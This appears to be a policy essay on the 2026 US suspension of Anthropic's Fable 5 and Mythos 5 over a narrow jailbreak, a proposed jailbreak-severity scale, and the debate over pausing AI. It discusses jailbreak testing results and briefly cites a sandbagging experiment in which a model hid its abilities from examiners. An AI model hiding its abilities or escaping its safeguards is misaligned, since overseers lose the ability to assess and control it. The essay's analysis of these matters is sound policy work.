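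On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not itself require a general shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew the order would cause one and wanted that result.

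Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. In a 26 June letter quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He did not clear Fable 5 until 30 June, when he lifted the controls on both models after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

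### What the letter establishes and what officials said anonymously

The Commerce Department did not publish the 12 June order, but Bloomberg News saw a copy. According to its report, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (The Straits Times), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. He did not explain why these two models needed restricting.

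Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials. They told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. One told Politico that they had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Someone close to Anthropic told Fortune that officials had suddenly demanded the model's removal within 90 minutes and had not mentioned a national security threat beforehand.

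These accounts are partly compatible, since hours of argument could have ended in a 90-minute ultimatum, but they conflict over how much officials explained. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, so officials had told it something by then.

Officials feared that people without approval could use the jailbreak to reach the model's full hacking ability. One official told Axios that Fable 5 should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China of having used the jailbreak, but Semafor did not learn what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company.

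Other complaints concerned Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed the company's response to the vulnerability. *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, in The Decoder, reports that officials also objected to Anthropic releasing Fable 5 without waiting for a new government clearinghouse. This complaint is weak because Trump's order did not tell developers to wait for the clearinghouse. The order gave agencies until 2 July to set it up and made it responsible for coordinating efforts to find and fix software flaws.

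It is also unclear whether the officials who issued the order consulted the government's technical experts. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, is not mainly a model-testing agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models but cannot restrict them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have tested the versions of Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the suspension, and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If they already thought so on 12 June, the department either did not ask them or decided against their view.

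### Poor sorting, strictness or a different comparison

Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a particular task and little else. If that is true, finding one is a poor way to tell dangerous models from safe ones. For example, if 5% of models were dangerous, and all of those and 95% of the safe ones had narrow jailbreaks, finding one would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 5.2%. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks, would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic says nobody had found one for Fable 5 in thousands of hours of testing by the company, the US and UK governments and private groups.

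CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* says the Amazon report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to the model's dangerous abilities were imminent. That was a prediction about what attackers would find next, and officials may have read more into the report than it could support. But they may also have known details that made its findings more worrying than an ordinary narrow jailbreak.

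Strictness explains part of the decision. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. The White House was similarly cautious with at least one competitor, asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). But strictness alone does not explain the timing, because the government had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, and officials who would block any model this capable could have objected then.

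Officials and Anthropic disagreed most clearly about what to compare Fable 5 with. Officials seem to have asked whether the safeguards had worked as promised, which they had not. Anthropic asked what an attacker would gain from Fable 5 over other models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. It also reports that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack.

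The choice of comparison greatly affects the blocking threshold, because *L* should count only the harm a model adds to what attackers can already do. With *L* at 100 and *B* at 1, as before, the threshold is about 1%. If attackers could do 99% of the same harm with other models, *L* falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 50%. So officials and Anthropic could have agreed on everything Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers and still disagreed about blocking it.

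Anthropic's comparison is the right one for judging harm, but it covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. A very dangerous model can also find easy flaws, so it matters more whether the same method would have unlocked harder tasks that weaker models cannot do. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but outsiders know too little about the method to check. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the jailbreak as minor at most, but says this view is based on very limited knowledge of the specifics.

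More than 100 security professionals and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good but not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that the order deprived defenders of the best tools while Chinese models were only months behind. These arguments are in tension, because if other models are just as useful to attackers, defenders can use them too. Both can be true if Mythos 5 is better only at harder tasks. But then a jailbreak that unlocked those tasks in Fable 5 would be serious, which makes the officials' worry easier to understand.

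### Was it a false alarm?

A trial using the version of Fable 5 released on 9 June could settle this. Skilled testers would use Amazon's method on difficult hacking tasks, then try the same tasks with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. If they did no better with Fable 5, the order was a false alarm, at least as a response to this jailbreak. If the method unlocked much of what Mythos 5 can do, officials were right to worry, even though Amazon's examples were trivial. CAISI has tested the original safeguards, so it may already know the answer. Proof that a Chinese group had used the jailbreak would support the order only if the group got something from Fable 5 that it could not have got elsewhere.

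The suspension seems more likely than not to have been a false alarm, though much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Independent tests after the model's return also favour the company. FAR.AI, a non-profit, tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic had added a new classifier by then, so the result is only indirect evidence about the version officials blocked. Zero successes in 1,500 attempts is also compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 500, which a patient attacker might find worthwhile.

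Gaining time to strengthen government systems is a better argument for the order than the jailbreak. A few weeks' delay does much less harm than a permanent ban, which makes *B* smaller. If *L* is 1 and *B* falls from 1 to 0.1, the threshold drops from 50% to about 9%, so a temporary block could be sensible even if the model is probably safe. Trump's order had given agencies until 2 July to prioritise defending their most sensitive systems, and Fable 5 returned the day before. This may be a coincidence, since Lutnick did not mention that work in his post about the end of the controls.

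The delay was disruptive too. Anthropic described the order as recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. The order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### Why the controls ended so soon

The official reason for ending the controls was that Anthropic had fixed the problem. The company worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming than before.

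If Anthropic's tests are right, however, the classifier improved safety very little, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The classifier also does little about the broader fear that somebody will find a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic considers likely in the long run. Officials either decided the danger was smaller than they had feared or accepted a partial fix.

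The government also obtained concessions that had little to do with Amazon's discovery. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and substantial computing power. An official who mainly wanted more influence over the next release could reasonably have considered this a success.

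Pressure probably helped bring about the reversal, but it is hard to say how much. Security professionals, customers and foreign partners all had reasons to complain, and Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, which gave it a strong incentive to settle. The reversal fits the theory that officials avoid mistakes that attract complaints, but the original order does not, because Anthropic was certain to protest. Fortune (2026) mentions an argument that the company might have avoided the crisis with a different approach to political communication. If so, the outcome depended partly on relationships unrelated to how dangerous the model was.

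Anthropic's relations with US officials were unusually bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had gone to court over it. Transformer notes that this makes it hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The same officials might have handled a report about another developer with a phone call, and the public might never have heard about it. We therefore can't tell from one order how often officials block safe models, or how many warnings about dangerous ones they have set aside. But the order does show that the US government can take a frontier model out of use within days, without a new law or a published standard.

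### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a four-criteria scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
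| Breadth | It helps with narrow targets only | It works for many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Ease of discovery | It requires specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

Techzine saw the proposal as Anthropic's attempt to write rules for the whole industry. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published version 1.0 of a similar system. The system scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the system before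 then.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score 0 for capability gain, and its overall rating would be low however easy it was to use. The Forum's system therefore matches Anthropic's position in the disagreement about comparison. Its approach is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but less suitable for deciding whether a model should be on the market. The scores describe a jailbreak that somebody has already found, while officials were worried about what attackers might find next.

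The comparison also changes as other models improve. If several developers release powerful models with weak safeguards, attackers gain less from jailbreaking any one of them, so the jailbreak's score falls even though the world has become more dangerous. FAR.AI's results suggest that this could matter soon. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and would cost more than $14,200 for Fable 5, if one exists at all. A regulator using the scale would need a separate way to judge the combined risk from all available models.

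### The testing framework that nobody published

Trump's order of 2 June was supposed to give companies a regular route to government review. Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House meeting three days later. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished in September. The administration later refused to give key documents about it to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement to settle, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

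A developer outside these meetings would have trouble deciding whether to take part, and the public cannot tell whether the framework would have changed the decision about Fable 5. Keeping the hacking test secret is justified, because publishing it could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But the government could still publish the level of danger that leads to a restriction.

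The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI should judge how dangerous a model is, and that export officials should be able to restrict it only on the basis of CAISI's written findings. To suspend a model already in public use, the government would have to find broad and continuing harm and explain this to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened the suspension of Fable 5, which lasted eighteen days. The requirement for written findings might have prevented it, or shown that officials had better reasons than they gave.

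By December the administration was also carrying out a separate accord with six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments cover how companies monitor their own models, and the milestones the White House announced did not include criteria for when officials may suspend a model.

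## Whether blocking too much would serve safety

The suspension of Fable 5 was probably a false alarm, but the author of the 2022 reply might have welcomed it anyway, since blocking a safe model also slows AI down. The case for deliberate obstruction rests on four claims:

1. Without delay, AI will very probably cause a catastrophe.
2. Regulation slows down whatever it covers.
3. Delay makes the catastrophe less likely.
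4. The benefits that people lose through delay are small compared with extinction.

Nobody can yet settle how likely a catastrophe is, how much regulation slows AI or whether delay would help, but these are questions of fact. Weighing the lost benefits against extinction is partly a question of values.

The reply's author accepted that an AI agency would cause suffering, for example by holding back a start-up that might have cured Alzheimer's disease a decade before AGI arrived. But the author argued that if AI is on course to kill everyone, the usual complaint about regulators, that they impede production, becomes a reason to want them.

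### How likely the catastrophe has to be

MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt AI development. Many researchers think extinction is much less likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The paper argues that even a 10% chance should be enough for governments to act.

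Whether 10% is enough to justify delay depends on how much of the risk the delay would remove and how much harm it would do. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argued that governments would handle the risk badly, and two people who discussed his post suggested a way to compare the benefits and harms of delay. One of them, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that about 0.7% of the world's population died each year before the pandemic. If advanced AI would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year pause would mean that about 0.7% of people die who would otherwise have lived. For people alive today, the pause would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

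Barnett thought a pause might achieve this but was not convinced. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expected a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI to lower the risk by at least ten percentage points.

Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe without delay and *d* the share of that risk that the delay removes. On Barnett's measure, a one-year delay is worthwhile if *qd* is more than 0.7%, and a ten-year delay is worthwhile if *qd* is more than about 6.8%.

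| Chance of catastrophe without delay | Share of the risk that one year must remove | Share of the risk that ten years must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 7% | 68% |
| 1% | 70% | Impossible |
| 0.5% | Impossible | Impossible |

Someone who puts the risk at 80% should accept even a fairly ineffective delay. At 10%, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it removes about two thirds of the risk, which would be hard for an agency that cannot tell dangerous systems from safe ones.

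The bar is too high if AI would have prevented only some of these deaths. The bar also leaves out future generations. If 100 people would live in the future for every person alive today, and their lives count equally, the bar for a one-year delay drops from 0.7 points to less than 0.01. Barnett considers it reasonable to care more about people who already exist, including his own family and friends, and no discovery about AI could show whether he is right.

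Obstruction might also create risks. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, commented on Tabarrok's post that the regulation favoured by people who put the risk above 80% had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, because it might lead to totalitarianism or because governments might be worse than companies at alignment. If it adds two percentage points of risk, then to be worthwhile a one-year delay must remove 3.4% of the original risk when that risk is 80%, and 27% when it is 10%. Two people who take extinction seriously could therefore reasonably disagree about the same agency.

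### Slowing safety research along with AI

A reviewer who cannot tell dangerous research from safe research will block some safety research too. The usual answer is that regulation would slow dangerous AI more than it would slow safety research, but the difference has to be large enough. Suppose that dangerous AI is 10 years away and a way to make it safe is 15 years away. If an agency makes both take twice as long, the way to make AI safe arrives ten years after dangerous AI instead of five. For it to arrive in time, the agency must slow dangerous AI at least 1.5 times as much as it slows safety research.

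A limit on the size of training runs might restrict dangerous AI development while sparing much safety research, which often uses small or existing models. An agency that judges applications one at a time could instead block safety research and approve dangerous projects. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, published in 2023 by the blogger 1a3orn, describes a fictional group that wants computing power for a harmless study of how models work inside. The agency keeps refusing the group but approves huge training runs by AI companies and defence contractors that know the forms and the officials. The story is invented and proves nothing, but the 2014 pause on pathogen research did stop work on treatments that officials wanted to continue.

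Rules aimed at the wrong harm could also take up the time of the people best placed to notice a more serious one. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* gives the example of Alice, who has to stop investigating her suspicions about a new model because it is slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, which the law does not allow. This holds up the launch, which might please an advocate of delay, but the model will still launch before anyone has finished looking for the danger.

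The timing of a delay also matters. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the time of AGI would have about half the benefits of a ten-year pause. Researchers could then study systems much like the ones they feared. An agency that delays AI through clumsiness cannot choose when the delay happens, so it may come mostly in years when safety researchers have less to learn from.

### Work that moves elsewhere

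A national ban may move AI development abroad. In another of 1a3orn's scenarios, a hit film about a killer AI frightens the United States into shutting down its AI companies. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, and China carries on. Within one to four years, AI is as advanced as before, but the leading projects are in countries less concerned about safety. Nearly all the safety research done in America during the ban is useless because researchers did it on systems that were too weak.

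The estimates by Scher and colleagues make this a serious objection to a ban in one country. They think a US pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people worried about AI are too quick to treat a temporary delay as worthless. This is a fair criticism. A six-month delay could be valuable if safety researchers used it well, but not if it also gave the lead to a more reckless developer.

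The reply's author expected other governments to follow, because governments tend to copy one another's regulators, and predicted that China would soon match an American AI agency. Grace's examples partly support this. Hardly any country pursues cloning or genetic modification of humans, although no explicit international agreement prevents it and some countries might gain an advantage. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. But governments see a more immediate military and economic advantage in AI, so they may be less willing to hold back.

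Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution. For example, she writes that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her list shows that restraint is common, but because she chose cases where it happened, the list does not show how often regulation has little effect, as when Italy allowed ChatGPT back without requiring a less capable model.

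Work could also move to projects that the rules exempt. Tabarrok points out that governments restricted civilian nuclear power while they raced to build nuclear weapons, and expects them to do much the same with AI. If he is right, an agency could obstruct useful products and leave the most dangerous projects untouched.

### An agency that could stop everything

Tabarrok argues more broadly that politicians have little reason to care about harm that happens abroad or after they leave office, and strong reasons to protect well-organised groups at home. His main example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, an early success of the environmental movement. By his account, it now obstructs solar and wind farms while exempting oil and gas projects. He thinks AI safety campaigners should not expect to do much better.

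Kokotajlo replied that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, but believe the world is in greater danger without it. He compared it to surgery on a patient who will probably die otherwise. The comparison works if catastrophe is the likely outcome, but a doctor would hesitate to perform the same operation on a patient with a 90% chance of recovering without it.

Another commenter asked why anyone would instead trust companies, which care about the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok answered that companies can be better than governments at planning ahead. A retiring farmer, for instance, will not exhaust the soil, because buyers would then pay less for the farm. But nobody pays an AI company more for sparing strangers a disaster. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but he doubts that governments can reliably improve them.

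An agency powerful enough to halt AI might also abuse that power. The reply's author was not very worried, because regulators do harm by withholding useful things, while other parts of government commit mass killings. This fairly describes the FDA, but an agency that could inspect every large data centre and question researchers about their work would have more ways to do harm.

The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether AGI or its regulation is the greater threat to freedom, and partly about values, such as whether tyranny is worse than extinction. One person in the discussion of Tabarrok's post preferred human extinction to a stagnant totalitarian world. The reply's author would rather have any dictator control AI than have nobody control it. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, supports a pause partly because he thinks AGI would make such a regime more likely.

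### A ban that accepts false alarms

Some proposals openly accept broad prohibition because their supporters doubt that anyone can tell where the danger begins. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium. The most detailed proposal is an agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues for MIRI's governance team. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every mental task, until people can develop it safely, and that might take decades.

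Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous either, so they would set limits well below the level they fear. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of their proposal, goes further and presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

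The proposed 2025 agreement would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. This would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

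Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Working together, they could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24.

The agreement also restricts research, because better methods would make these limits useless. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to produce a given ability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, in a little more than four years, 16 chips could produce in a week an ability that takes 10^24 operations to produce today.

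The restrictions cover four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing power it needs
- ways to spread training across many places or evade the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and self-driving cars, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

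A new international body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit, and could change the definitions later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the United States and China would at first be the only members of a council above this body, and either could veto its decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each training run between the two limits. The body could also authorise specialised runs, such as those for medicine or safety research.

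The limits on training require little judgement about danger, but the research rules require a lot. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an advance equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Its inventors first demonstrated it on translation, so an official who exempted narrow applications might well have allowed it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is one of the difficulties in checking whether countries comply.

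Someone would also have to decide when to end the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods work. Reviewers would then have to tell dangerous AI from safe AI again, though probably with better tools.

The drafters acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI, end America's lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They argue that this is less dangerous than letting perhaps one to ten people control a superintelligence. The agreement would also allow targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence if other measures failed. A false alarm could then mean bombing a harmless data centre, which is far worse than losing a useful product, the harm usually cited in arguments about overcaution.

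Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. By autumn 2026, MIRI could cite calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, a much weaker measure than a ban lasting decades.

### Narrower rules

Other proposals, such as the treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would let large projects continue unless reviewers found a problem. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the proposal, projects above a compute threshold would need audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if it found the risks unacceptable.

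This would cause far fewer false alarms than MIRI's agreement, but it depends on auditors recognising an unacceptable risk. They might not always do so, since examiners in the sandbagging experiment recommended releasing a model that was hiding its abilities. A supporter could reply that auditors would do better with more access, and that their methods will improve.

Bullock (2026) defends "radical optionality", which aims to keep governments able to respond as they learn more about AI. He considers it compatible with making companies pay for the harm they cause, and with requiring them to reduce risks while letting them choose how. *Radical Optionality*, a longer paper on the idea, takes seriously the view that barriers to nuclear power have cost hundreds of thousands of lives through air pollution. Liability suits harms that a company can survive and pay for, but not extinction.

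At minimum, Kokotajlo wanted companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. At the other extreme, he suggested a single United Nations project in which countries would vote on each major training run. He thought some of these alternatives were better than a pause and easier to pass, but easier for industry to corrupt. A simple pause leaves less to negotiate, so a large company would have fewer chances to obtain an exemption.

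Supporters of broad and narrow rules could still agree on where to start. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking AI chips, sharing some information and researching ways to check each other's compliance. A government could do all of this before deciding whether to block anything.
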